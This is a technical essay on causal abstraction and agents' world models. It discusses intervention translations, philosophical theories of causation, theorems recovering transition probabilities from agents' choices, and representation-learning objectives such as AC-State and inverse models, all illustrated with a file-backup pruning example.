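### Relabelling the lost backup

A defender of the coarse model could relabel pruning as a direct intervention on Y. This intervention replaces the rule "Y = F" with "if F = 1, the file opens with probability 0.9", which is the true probability after pruning. The prediction is then correct, and the model still includes F.

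The defender got the 0.9 from the result of pruning and wrote it into the label, so the model could not have predicted it. The model still has no variable for the backup, so a reviewer reading it would not learn that the backup was gone.

Switching to a non-circular dictionary is not enough to prevent this. Pruning changes only one of the coarse model's two variables, so the new label fits the single-variable dictionary. A version of it also fits the perfect-only dictionary, because F is always 1 when the agent prunes from the starting state, and the defender can therefore say that pruning gives Y a 0.9 chance of being 1 whatever F is. Allowing only interventions that fix a variable at a definite value would exclude both labels. But pruning might then have no translation, in which case the model could not be tested on it.

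A reviewer can close the loophole with three rules:

1. Every tool must have a translation.
2. The translation must follow from what the tool does to the state, and the reviewer must fix it before looking at Y.
3. A tool counts as an intervention on Y only if it changes the process that produces Y from the state.

Pruning removes the backup but does not change how the system opens or restores files. It leaves F at 1, so it translates to "do nothing", as it did under τ-abstraction, and the coarse model fails again.

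Watching the agent for longer also reveals the relabelling. Suppose the agent prunes the backup, the disk survives the month, and the agent then does nothing. The file's chance of opening in the following month is again 0.9, whereas it is 1 if the agent does nothing from the starting state. To predict this, the coarse model would have to record that the rule for Y has changed and, under tool set 3, when copying the primary changes it back. As long as the primary exists, that record contains the same information as B.

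### When a skill acts as a clean intervention

Cohen builds the separation between state and process into his framework. The agent neither acts nor observes while the process that produces the outcome is running.

The robot has an arm, a camera and some dominoes. Its skills include setting up a layout, picking up or placing a domino, putting a barrier between two dominoes, and choosing which domino to push. The process starts with a push on the chosen domino and ends when everything has stopped falling. The outcome records the final state of every domino.

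Suppose dominoes 1, 2 and 3 stand in a row and the push comes from the end nearest domino 1. If domino 1 falls, so does domino 3, but this prediction fails if the robot removes domino 2. Predicting domino 3 from domino 2 is more reliable, since it still works if the robot removes domino 1 or puts a barrier behind it. Cohen calls a predictive rule a mechanism if it still holds after many further actions. The rule must hold in more than one layout, because if the robot sets up the same layout every time, the outcome never varies and every domino's final state trivially predicts every other's.

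A clean intervention, which Cohen calls surgical, makes exactly one mechanism obsolete, installs a new one and leaves the others intact. Skills that set variables to fixed values in a structural causal model have three properties:

- **They are effective.** The target variable ends up with the same value whatever the starting state.
- **They overwrite.** If the agent uses two skills on the same variable, only the later one matters.
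- **They commute.** If the agent uses two skills on different variables, the order does not matter.

An engineer can check these properties by running the skills from different states and in different orders. The properties also make relabelling harder, because a label has to fit both what an action does on one occasion and how it combines with other actions. But Cohen warns that not every system has a useful model of this kind. Even the dominoes do not fit a single causal graph, because pushing a different domino can reverse many of the arrows.

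In the file example, we can treat P and B as the recorded outcome. Pruning is a clean intervention on B because it always sets B to 0 and leaves P alone. Copying the primary is not, because the new value of B depends on P. This matters if the agent can also delete only the primary. If it starts at (P, B) = (1, 1), copies the primary and then deletes it, it ends at (0, 1) and the backup survives. If it deletes the primary and then copies, it ends at (0, 0). A reviewer who translated the copy tool as "set B to 1" would miss this way of losing the file.

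Whether a skill is a clean intervention also depends on the variables. Deleting both copies changes P and B together, so it is not a clean intervention on either, but under tool set 1 it is a clean intervention on F.

### Does causation need an agent?

Philosophers also disagree about whether actions only help people discover causes or are part of what causation means. Peter Menzies and Huw Price argued in 1993 that they are part of its meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, their theory is that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B.

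Critics say this theory is circular because bringing something about already means causing it. Menzies and Price reply that people know from early childhood what it is like to achieve one thing by doing another, and that this experience does not require a prior concept of causation.

Critics also say the theory is too human-centred. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, though nobody can move the plates. Menzies and Price reply that the earthquake resembles situations that people can control, such as seismologists' simulations of moving plates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes this reply because small models often leave out processes that matter at full scale, so the resemblance has to be between the causal processes themselves. Appealing to that resemblance assumes causation, which the theory was supposed to explain without assuming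 it.

Choosing an action freely also isn't enough to separate causes from correlations. If an experimenter freely chose to set a barometer's dial to match the air pressure, the dial would still predict storms without causing them. Similarly, a drug might do nothing itself, while giving it helps patients through a placebo effect.

James Woodward's interventionism replaces the free agent with conditions on how the change comes about. For a process to count as an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y:

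1. it must fully determine X, overriding X's usual causes
2. it must not affect Y except through X
3. it must not itself result from anything that affects Y by another route
4. it must leave Y's other causes unchanged, apart from those on the path through X.

Both human actions and natural events can meet these conditions, so the theory applies to earthquakes without needing an agent who could cause one. The conditions mention causes, so the theory does not define causation in non-causal terms. But they do not require anyone to know already whether X causes Y, so an experiment can still answer that question. Sofia's dictionary, by contrast, depends on her view about A and B, which she uses to decide whether Omar has intervened on B.

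The two theories may be closer than this suggests. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) argues that the view he shares with Menzies is closer to Woodward's than Woodward believes, and that each view has something the other lacks.

An agency theorist could defend F as the right causal variable for an agent that has tool set 1 and so cannot change the backup separately. On Woodward's account, the backup is still a cause of whether the file opens, because a fault that wiped only the backup would make the file less likely to open. A reviewer deciding whether to add a pruning tool needs to know about that cause before the agent can act on it.

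Woodward's conditions also help when a reviewer has only the agent's logs. Suppose that the disk gives a warning before it fails and the agent prunes the backup only when it sees this warning. Every pruned file in the logs is then lost, so pruning appears to carry a 100% risk of loss when the true risk is 10%. The agent did prune the backups, but its choices break the third condition because they depend on the state of the disk, which also affects whether files are lost. Pruning at random times would avoid the problem.

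## Inferring an agent's causal model from what it can do

How well an agent performs is evidence of what it has learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent cannot reliably reach many different goals without knowing what its actions lead to. They also show how to work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

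### What the 2025 theorem assumes

The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent must be able to reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. It sees the whole state and never chooses at random.

The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other, which is a serious limitation here because it excludes irreversible damage. In the file example, no tool can restore the file once both copies are gone, so the theorem does not apply to any of the three tool sets. To use the example anyway, suppose the agent also has a reset tool that restores both copies from an archive. A tester could provide such a tool in a simulation.

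The theorem concerns agents that accept goals. A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as requiring a maintenance robot to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

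Richens and colleagues measure an agent's competence with two numbers, a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would reach a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must reach it at least 40% of the time. They make no assumption about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

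### Recovering probabilities from choices

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible predictions. Suppose a tester wants to know how likely the file is to survive the month if the agent prunes the backup while both copies exist. The true answer is 0.9, but the tester does not know this. The tester picks a number k and gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

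- do nothing in the first month, then prune 20 times from the starting state and have the file survive at most k times
- reset in the first month, then prune 20 times from the starting state and have the file survive more than k times.

The first action only signals which alternative the agent is pursuing. The agent can always reset to the starting state, so its chance of success depends only on how risky pruning is. An ideal agent picks the more probable alternative.

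| k | Chance of at most k survivals | Chance of more than k | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.32 | 0.68 | More than 17 |
| 18 | 0.61 | 0.39 | At most 18 |
| 19 | 0.88 | 0.12 | At most 19 |

As the tester raises k, the ideal agent switches at k = 18. Dividing 18 by the 20 attempts gives an estimate of 0.9, which happens to be exactly right. In general, the agent switches at the median number of survivals, which is always close to the average.

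An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the worse alternative only when it is at least half as likely as the better one. The agent could bet on more than 18 survivals, which has probability 0.39 against 0.61 for 18 or fewer, but not on more than 19. It therefore switches at 18 or 19, and the tester's estimate is 0.9 or 0.95.

For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Richens and colleagues prove that

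|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the opening signal adds one, so 20 attempts require a depth of 41. For pruning, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.212 |
| 401 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.067 |

An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 401 reveals as much about its causal model as a perfect agent limited to goals of depth 41.

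Shallow goals reveal much less. With six attempts or fewer, the file is more likely than not to survive every time, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so an ideal agent would answer exactly as if pruning were harmless. If a tool destroyed the file only once in a thousand uses, the answers would not change until the goal involved 693 attempts, a depth of 1,387. Other goals might expose the risk sooner, but Richens and colleagues also conclude that an agent with a limited horizon or an imperfect success rate may not need to learn about rare transitions, which include rare but disastrous side effects.

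### Why one-step agents need no model

Some agents care only about the state that immediately follows their next action. If such an agent has to keep the file for one month, it should do nothing. To choose correctly, it needs to know only that doing nothing is the best option, not whether pruning would have kept the file with probability 0.9 or 0.2.

Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one-step agent's choices place no limits on any transition probability. Any list of the agent's preferred actions, one for each state and goal, would also be optimal in a world where every action has the same effects, because all actions are equally good there. This is true whatever the transition probabilities in that world are, so the list cannot rule out any value for them. A one-step agent might still have a detailed world model, but its success doesn't show that it has one.

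### What the experiments add

Real agents often do well on most goals and fail completely on a few. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents because its failure rate is for the worst case. To test whether the method still works on them, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and then applied a simplified version of the method to each agent.

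Every agent failed completely on at least some goals, but the method still worked well for the better-trained ones. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. For the best-trained agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 50 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.034, but increasing it to 600 only cut the error to 0.031. The remaining error is probably due to gaps in what the agents themselves had learned.

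These agents were model-based, meaning that each learned an explicit model of its environment and planned with it. The recovery method had no access to that model, so the experiments support the claim that a tester can recover a model from behaviour. The proof supports the claim that an agent built without a model ends up with one anyway, but the experiments do not test it.

### A model of the agent's own actions

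The recovered model contains one set of probabilities for each action the agent can take and nothing about other actions. If the agent has tool set 1 and the reset tool, the only states that occur are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent knows anything beyond what is in F. If the agent can also prune, it must know roughly how risky pruning is in order to do well on long goals that involve pruning. So the knowledge an agent needs to be competent grows with its action set, as does the coarsest valid model. But an agent that recently received the pruning tool may still use it badly, in which case the theorem does not apply.

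Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, build this restriction into their version of the theorem. They work with affordances, the actions that have their intended effect in a given situation. For example, a robot gripper can pick up a block beside it but not one across the room. They prove that a competent planner's choices encode accurate predictions about its affordances, but they don't prove this for other actions.

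A simulated task also tested whether such partial models are useful for planning. A robot arm had to bring three blocks together, and a language model predicted the result of each move. When the planner considered every move, it found no successful plan within its budget of four simulations. When the language model first selected the feasible moves, the planner needed 2.75 simulations on average and finished the task in five steps. This is good evidence that planning benefits from ignoring impossible actions. It doesn't show that the language model knew nothing about those actions, since the planner that considered every move used the same model to predict their results.

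Even for the agent's own actions, transition probabilities do not always determine which variables cause which. The tool that deletes both copies might delete the primary, after which a synchronization service removes the backup. It might instead delete the backup, after which the service removes the primary, or it might delete each copy separately. The month ends at (0, 0) in every case, so an agent can predict the tool's effect perfectly without knowing which copy's deletion, if either, causes the other's. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that almost all transition probabilities are compatible with either direction of causation between two variables at the same time step.

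Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, adds that transition probabilities do not generally determine what would have happened under a different action. Suppose two tools each leave a file intact with probability 0.9, and the agent uses one and loses the file. If the same disk fault makes both tools fail, the other tool would have lost the file too, but if their faults are independent, it would have left the file intact with probability 0.9. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but estimates of how much harm the agent's choice caused would differ.

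### Randomness and hidden states

Many agents choose partly at random, and most see only part of their environment's state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

If an agent randomizes, the tester looks at which alternative it is more likely to choose. The failure rate must now be below ½, because an agent with a failure rate of ½ could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. With 20 prunings and a failure rate of 0.2, the maximum error is about 0.18, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never randomizes.

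Cifuentes also shows that deterministic agents need not be as general as the original theorem supposes. Each goal can offer just two sequences instead of covering every possible order of survivals and losses. For example, the file might have to survive r prunings in a row or be lost on the first attempt. The chance of 21 survivals is 0.109, just above the 0.1 chance of an immediate loss, and the chance of 22 is 0.098, just below it. An ideal agent therefore switches from the first sequence to the second when r rises from 21 to 22, which implies that the survival probability is between about 0.897 and 0.901.

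The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This works because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. By acting at random, the agent eventually makes all the required attempts, and it only has to judge at the start which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if delays were penalized. It also fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, because an agent to which every state looks the same can then be optimal without knowing any transition probability. People usually set goals that they can check by looking, which limits what we can conclude from the theorem about ordinary agents.

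Nayebi avoids the difficulty by using bets about future observations. Suppose the agent can see whether the file opens but not whether the backup exists, and must bet on whether the file will still open after 12 months of doing nothing. If the backup exists, the file certainly will open. If the agent has pruned the backup, the chance is 0.9¹², or about 0.28. An agent that kept no record of the pruning would have to bet the same way in both situations. Its best strategy would be to always bet that the file opens, but this would still fall about 30% short of the best possible success rate, averaged over the two situations. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent can bet well on average only if its memory distinguishes histories that call for opposite, confident bets. This result does not need the reset tool.

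A bet on one month would not require the agent to remember the pruning, because the file probably opens either way. But the tester could offer a choice between betting on the file and entering a lottery with a 95% chance of winning. The lottery is the better choice only if the backup is gone, so the agent would then have to remember the pruning. So what an agent must know depends on the test goals as well as the tools. Nayebi also averages the failure rate over the test goals instead of using the worst case, which answers the objection that real agents fail some goals completely.

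### Learning from changes that others make

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) assumes a different kind of competence and reaches a stronger conclusion. The agent has one fixed objective and makes a single decision, but it must decide well after its environment changes. Each change is an intervention on one or more variables, or a random mixture of interventions, and the agent knows which change has occurred.

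They prove that if the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the full causal graph of the variables that influence its success, along with their probabilities. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments. If its decisions are nearly the best, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with a good enough causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes.

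An example shows how the proof works. Each month, a forecaster who has no access to the file bets on whether it will open. Engineers announce that they will delete both copies with probability q and otherwise only the backup. The file then opens with probability 0.9(1 − q), so the best bet changes from "opens" to "lost" when q reaches 4/9. A tester who sees the change at 4/9 can calculate x, the chance that the file opens without a backup, by solving x(1 − 4/9) = ½, which gives x = 0.9. The full proof finds many such switching points and uses them to reconstruct the causal relations, including those between variables the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt also tried the approach in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

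The forecaster cannot affect the disk because the theorem assumes an unmediated task, in which the agent's decision does not influence the other variables that determine its success. If we consider only the forecaster's actions, the file stays in its starting state, so a model with a single state would pass the exact test. Yet a forecaster who copes with the engineers' changes must know about the backup, and that knowledge comes from those changes rather than from the forecaster's actions.

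This counts against the simple claim that an agent's causal model follows its action set. A better claim would include every change the agent has to cope with, whoever makes it. Rubenstein and colleagues' exact test already allows for this, since the listed interventions don't have to be the agent's own. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To judge the patients' risks without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases, even though someone else gave it.

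Most agents affect their surroundings, contrary to the assumption that their actions leave the environment unchanged. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous car, which changes the traffic it drives through. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since proved the result for agents that affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). Their proof still relies on the agent's ability to adapt to changes, so it does not establish the simple claim.

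The requirement that the agent adapt to interventions on every variable in the environment is a bigger practical problem, because few real agents could do this. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that adapts to fewer changes still needs a causal model, though a less complete one.

Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, an agent that always deletes both copies together can ignore how the synchronization service works. But if a colleague might delete only the primary, the agent has to know whether the backup will disappear too.

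### A minimum but no maximum

All these theorems set a minimum on what a competent agent must know, but no maximum. Two agents with tool set 1 could behave identically on every goal, even if one has read the backup system's manual and the other has never encountered the idea of a backup. Richens and colleagues point out that their method can also underestimate what an agent knows if it understands its environment well but plans badly. They show that an agent's choices contain the information in the recovered model, but they don't claim that the agent uses that model to plan.

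Nayebi proves that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same bets must end up with matching memories, apart from how they label the contents. But the proof assumes that neither memory keeps distinctions the bets don't require. Some training objectives may push agents towards meeting this assumption by making them discard information.

A tester can also use the 2025 method to look for false beliefs. The tester must instead assume that the agent chooses nearly optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is correct. The method then recovers the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. An agent that believed pruning was harmless would bet on 20 survivals out of 20, giving an estimate of 1 instead of 0.9. If the agent might also plan poorly, the tester cannot be sure that the mistake is in its beliefs.

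## Testing whether learned representations follow the agent's actions

A tester has to examine an agent's encoder, which turns observations into representations, to find out what the agent has left out. The information an encoder keeps depends heavily on its training objective. Some objectives ignore actions, while others train the encoder to keep whatever reveals what the agent did. If the objective requires the representation to follow the agent's actions, finding that it does so mainly shows that training worked. A representation that followed the action set without such an objective would be stronger evidence about agents in general.

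### What four training objectives keep

Suppose the agent in the file example sees a screen that shows whether each copy exists, with a news ticker along the bottom. The screen has to include the backup because a representation reflects only what reaches the agent through its sensors, as *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023) notes.

Reconstruction trains the encoder φ together with a decoder d, which redraws the observation o from its representation. The loss is the squared difference between the two pictures:

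‖o − d(φ(o))‖².

An encoder trained on this objective keeps what is visible, including the ticker. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a divided freeway, where such an encoder records every car on the far side even though none of them can get in the driver's way. The paper also mentions a 1993 video game whose 2019 remake plays much the same but takes up 725 times as much storage. An encoder trained to redraw the remake would use most of its capacity on graphics.

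Reward-based bisimulation merges two states s and t if, for every action a and every group C of merged states,

r(s, a) = r(t, a) and p(C | s, a) = p(C | t, a).

Two states merge when they give the same reward now and the same chances of moving to each group. If the agent's reward depends on whether the file opens each month, (1, 1) and (1, 0) stay separate, because a disk failure can destroy the file only from (1, 0). But if the reward depends only on answering emails, all the file's states merge, whatever tools the agent has. Many side effects are things the agent can control but that don't affect its training reward, and Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) warn in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that practical methods of this kind may miss such things.

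A one-step inverse model guesses which action the agent took between two consecutive observations. Its loss is

−log q(aₜ | φ(oₜ), φ(oₜ₊₁)),

where q is the probability that the model gives to the actual action. The ticker doesn't help with this guess, so the encoder has no reason to keep it. Under tool set 2, the encoder has to separate (1, 1) from (1, 0), or pruning the backup would look like doing nothing.

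However, a one-step model can merge states that are far apart. Lamb and colleagues describe a ring of six states around which the agent can step forward or back. Suppose it can also stay put, an option added here. If the encoder merges each state with the one opposite, three codes remain, and stepping forward, stepping back and staying put still look different from one another. The loss is as low as it can be, but the encoder can't tell which side of the ring the agent is on. (Without the option to stay put, this would be harmless, because the lost information would depend only on how many steps had passed.)

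A multi-step inverse model guesses the first action on the way to an observation k steps later:

−log q(aₜ | φ(oₜ), φ(oₜ₊ₖ), k).

This separates the opposite states. If the agent starts in state 1 and is in state 4 three steps later, its first action must have been a move. If it is back in state 1, its first action may have been to stay put.

### AC-State

Lamb and colleagues built their method, AC-State, on this multi-step loss. They assume that the state of the world has two parts, s and e, that change separately:

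T(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · Tₑ(e′ | e).

The control-endogenous part, s, contains what the agent can change and anything that affects what it can change, such as an obstacle in a robot arm's path. The exogenous part, e, changes on its own and never influences s. Each observation must be enough to determine both s and e.

An encoder that copied the whole observation would also predict actions well, so AC-State needs a bottleneck. The objective is to find the encoder with the fewest distinct codes among those with the lowest loss. In practice, Lamb and colleagues penalize the amount of information that passes through the encoder and round each representation to the nearest entry in a finite codebook.

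Their proof first establishes that an encoder that keeps only s can reach the lowest loss, because exogenous details can't improve the best possible guess about an action. They then argue that no coarser encoder can, because for any two endogenous states there is some starting point from which reaching each one takes a different first action.

The proof assumes that s has finitely many values and changes deterministically, and that the agent gathers data by trying every action everywhere without reacting to e. It also assumes that the agent can reach any endogenous state from any other. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes irreversible changes, such as a robot getting permanently stuck. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also excludes them. In the file example, an agent choosing at random from tool set 2 would leave (1, 1) after 1.5 months on average and eventually reach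 (0, 0), where no tool has any effect. Almost all the data from a long run would then be useless for inferring actions.

Lamb and colleagues first tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved among nine positions in a three-by-three grid. They took about 14,000 photographs over six hours, with a television playing, lights flashing and people walking around in the background.

| Training objective | Arm position identified | Error in learned effects of actions |
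|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 20.82% | 82.2% |
| Predicting the next image | 21.30% | 76.4% |
| One-step inverse model | 86.75% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.83% | 0.52% |

The one-step model merged the three positions in the middle row, the kind of mistake the ring example predicts. A decoder that Lamb and colleagues trained on AC-State's codes redrew the arm correctly but left the television blank.

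In another experiment, the images showed nine mazes, each with its own randomly moving agent. AC-State received the actions of only one agent. After 3,000 samples, it had kept that agent's position almost perfectly and discarded the positions of the other eight. The nine agents were functionally identical, so only the actions could have determined whose position the encoder kept.

A harder version added actions that sent the agent back to the start. Within 25,000 samples, an agent that used AC-State's codes to plan its exploration found all 68 positions, compared with 20 for reconstruction and 25 for predicting the next image. The bottleneck had to allow enough codes. With 50 available, the agent found only 81% of the positions and the error in its learned dynamics was 25%, but with 80 it found every position and the error fell to zero.

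The last experiment used a simulator built from images of real houses. An agent moved at random between viewpoints while the camera tilted up or down at random. After 20,000 samples, AC-State was better than three alternatives both at identifying the viewpoint and at discarding the tilt.

### Where multi-step models fail

Levine and colleagues found two mistakes in the theory. One concerns periodic environments, where the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of steps. Suppose an agent at a junction can go left or right. Going left takes it through L1 and L2 and back to the junction, and going right takes it through R1 and R2 and back. Its actions make no difference anywhere else.

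The encoder has to distinguish L1 from R1 one step after the junction, and L2 from R2 two steps after it. But it never has to distinguish L1 from L2, because the model is given the number of steps. The smallest encoder therefore merges L1 with L2, and R1 with R2. Its output shows which loop the agent is on, but not whether the agent's next step leads back to the junction. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the agent can never reach L1 and L2 from the same place in the same number of steps.

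The other mistake concerns how far ahead the model has to look. Lamb and colleagues thought looking D steps ahead was enough, where D is the number of steps between the two places that are furthest apart. Suppose the right-hand loop has only one stop, R. No place is more than three steps from any other, but training gives the encoder a reason to tell L2 from R only at four steps, when the agent can reach L2 by going right first or R by going left first. Levine and colleagues prove that 2D² + D steps are always enough for non-periodic environments, or 21 steps when D is 3. They also construct environments where the required number grows with the square of D.

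Their corrected method, ACDF, looks further ahead and adds a loss for predicting the next code:

−log g(φ(oₜ₊₁) | φ(oₜ), aₜ).

Merging L1 with L2 now increases the loss, because the next code could be either the same code or the junction's. On a periodic version of the maze task, ACDF learned a usable encoder in 19 of 20 training runs, compared with 1 of 20 for AC-State. On the original maze task, both succeeded in every run.

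Levine and colleagues describe the failures as "edge cases", since AC-State should work if the agent can stay put in even one state. The file example has such states because one of the agent's actions is to do nothing. But the example falls outside the guarantee for both methods, because deletion is irreversible and the disk fails at random.

### Inverse models in 2026

Several recent papers use inverse models to prevent collapse. If a world model only has to predict its own next representation, it can score perfectly by giving every observation the same representation. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, prevent this by adding a one-step inverse model h to the forward predictor g. With zₜ = φ(oₜ), the loss is

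‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖².

If all the representations were the same, h could do no better than predict the average action. The method works with continuous movements and has no codebook, but it has no guarantee like AC-State's. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) instead trains the inverse model to recover a whole sequence of actions from the first and last representations. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) applies multi-step inverse prediction to the encoder of a game-playing agent.

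A one-step inverse loss may lead a model to represent the agent's own body better than the things the agent affects indirectly. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, Ivashkov and colleagues trained linear readouts to recover physical quantities from the model's representation. The readouts explained 99% of the variation in the agent's position but only 66% of the variation in the block's orientation. They explained 93% of the variation in orientation for a rival model that has no inverse loss and prevents collapse by spreading its representations out. The weakness did not appear in a task where a robot gripper moved a cube, but it matters for side effects because agents often do damage by bumping into things.

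Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, split the representation in two to keep uncontrolled information instead of discarding it. Training requires one part to reveal the agent's actions and penalizes the other part for revealing them. The planner uses only the first part. With 64 coloured rectangles moving along the edges of the image, their model succeeded in 57% of trials on the block-pushing task, compared with 27% for the model of Ivashkov and colleagues. The split assumes that the uncontrolled part of the world never affects the controlled part, so it doesn't cover a person working beside a robot.

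### Affordance models

An affordance model limits which actions the agent makes predictions about. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, start from an intent, the distribution over next states that an action is supposed to produce. Action a satisfies its intent Iₐ in state s to degree ε if

d(Iₐ(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε,

where P is the true distribution over next states, and d is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions' probabilities. The affordances are the pairs of states and actions that meet this condition.

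In the file example, suppose the copy tool's intent is that both copies exist immediately afterwards. The tool achieves this from (1, 1) and (1, 0), but not from (0, 0), where there is nothing to copy. The model would therefore cover copying only while the primary exists.

The tolerance ε can hide a risk. Suppose the intent of doing nothing is that the file opens next month. From (1, 0) this happens with probability 0.9, so the mismatch is 0.1, and a tolerance of 0.1 counts it as a success. In one version of the method, the planner then uses the intent in place of the real probabilities, so it would treat the file as safe. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that planning this way costs at most

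2εγR / (1 − γ)²

in total reward, where ε is now the largest mismatch for any state and action and R is the maximum reward per step. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this comes to 18. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Another version learns real transition probabilities from data, but only for the affordances, and treats all other pairs as impossible. It would learn the 10% risk, but it doesn't predict what happens when an action fails to achieve its intent, even though a failed action can do damage.

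In simulated grids larger than 15 by 15, planning with affordances took much less time than planning with the full model. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, by Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, extended the method to actions that take several steps. In a simulated taxi task, the agent learned 2,000 affordances, half as many as in a set written by hand, and smaller sets let it learn from less experience. Affordance models follow the agent's actions by construction, but they also depend on a designer's idea of what each action is for. In both papers, the designers chose the intents in advance.

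### Same world, different actions

The most direct test of whether representations follow actions is to keep the world the same, change what the agent can do in it, and compare the resulting encoders. Few experiments do this. The clearest is a small one by Ivashkov and colleagues, who used images of a triangle that moved and rotated at random. The triangle moved the same way in every condition, and the conditions differed only in which movements the model received as its own actions. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a decoder to redraw the triangle.

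| Movements recorded as actions | What the decoder drew |
|---|---|
| None | The same average smear for every image |
| Position | A blurred blob in the right place |
| Position and rotation | A sharp triangle in the right place, pointing the right way |

The last two rows provide the best evidence. Rotation was equally visible in both conditions, but the encoder kept the triangle's orientation only when rotation was one of the actions. The first row is weaker evidence, because with no actions there was no inverse loss to prevent collapse. The experiment used one tiny simulated world and compared pictures rather than measurements. Ivashkov and colleagues also trained models on several worlds of moving dots, and the number of important dimensions in the representation matched the number that the agent controlled. However, the worlds in those experiments differed along with the actions.

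Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, varied whether the agent could act. Three flashing lights followed one of two causal patterns. In one, the first light triggered the second, which triggered the third. In the other, the first light triggered both of the others, the third after a longer delay. A neural network had to identify the pattern, which it could not do just by observing the undisturbed lights.

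When the lights appeared as blurred spots in an image, networks that chose which lights to switch on solved the task after a few thousand trials. Networks that only watched someone else's choices did too, as long as labels showed which light had been switched. Without the labels, networks needed about 50,000. Lansdell measured the networks' answers, not what information their representations retained, but the result suggests that seeing labelled interventions matters more than carrying them out.

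Comparisons between bodies are harder to interpret. *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2018) examines representations for a legged robot, where the centre of mass matters more than the joint angles, and for a wheeled robot, where position matters more than orientation. But the two robots have different state variables, so the comparison changes more than the body.

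Other researchers try to remove the dependence on the robot's body. *SCAR* (2026) presents a system that learns a shared description of actions from video, so that movements recorded on one robot can be used to make predictions for another. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a single world model for many robots, in which every action is a list of 31 numbers, with zeros for the parts a robot lacks. A one-armed robot using this model relies on an encoder that also learned from two-armed robots. The information such a model keeps may therefore reflect the actions of every robot in its training data rather than those of the robot using it.

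### Following actions unprompted

In the triangle and maze experiments, the loss required the encoder to keep information about actions. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study an objective that doesn't ask for a guess about each action. An agent instead maximizes its empowerment,

max I(Z; S⁺ | s₀),

which is the amount of information that its choice of skill Z gives about the future state S⁺, starting from s₀. They prove that, under idealized assumptions, two states get the same "forward" representation if the actions available in each lead to the same outcomes. This is true even if the actions have different names, as when two buttons in a game swap functions. A second command that did exactly what pruning does would therefore leave this representation unchanged. But empowerment still rewards control, so here too the objective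 explains why the representation follows the agent's actions.

Ivashkov and colleagues removed the inverse loss from a model of a single moving dot, so the loss no longer rewarded control. The model still received every action as an input, but the encoder gave every image nearly the same representation. Byrd and colleagues tested the rival model that spreads its representations out and has no inverse loss. Its success rate on the block-pushing task fell from 96% with a clean background to 1% with two moving rectangles at the edge of the image. In a task with a two-jointed arm, the rectangles left so little information about the arm in the model's representation that a decoder couldn't redraw the arm.

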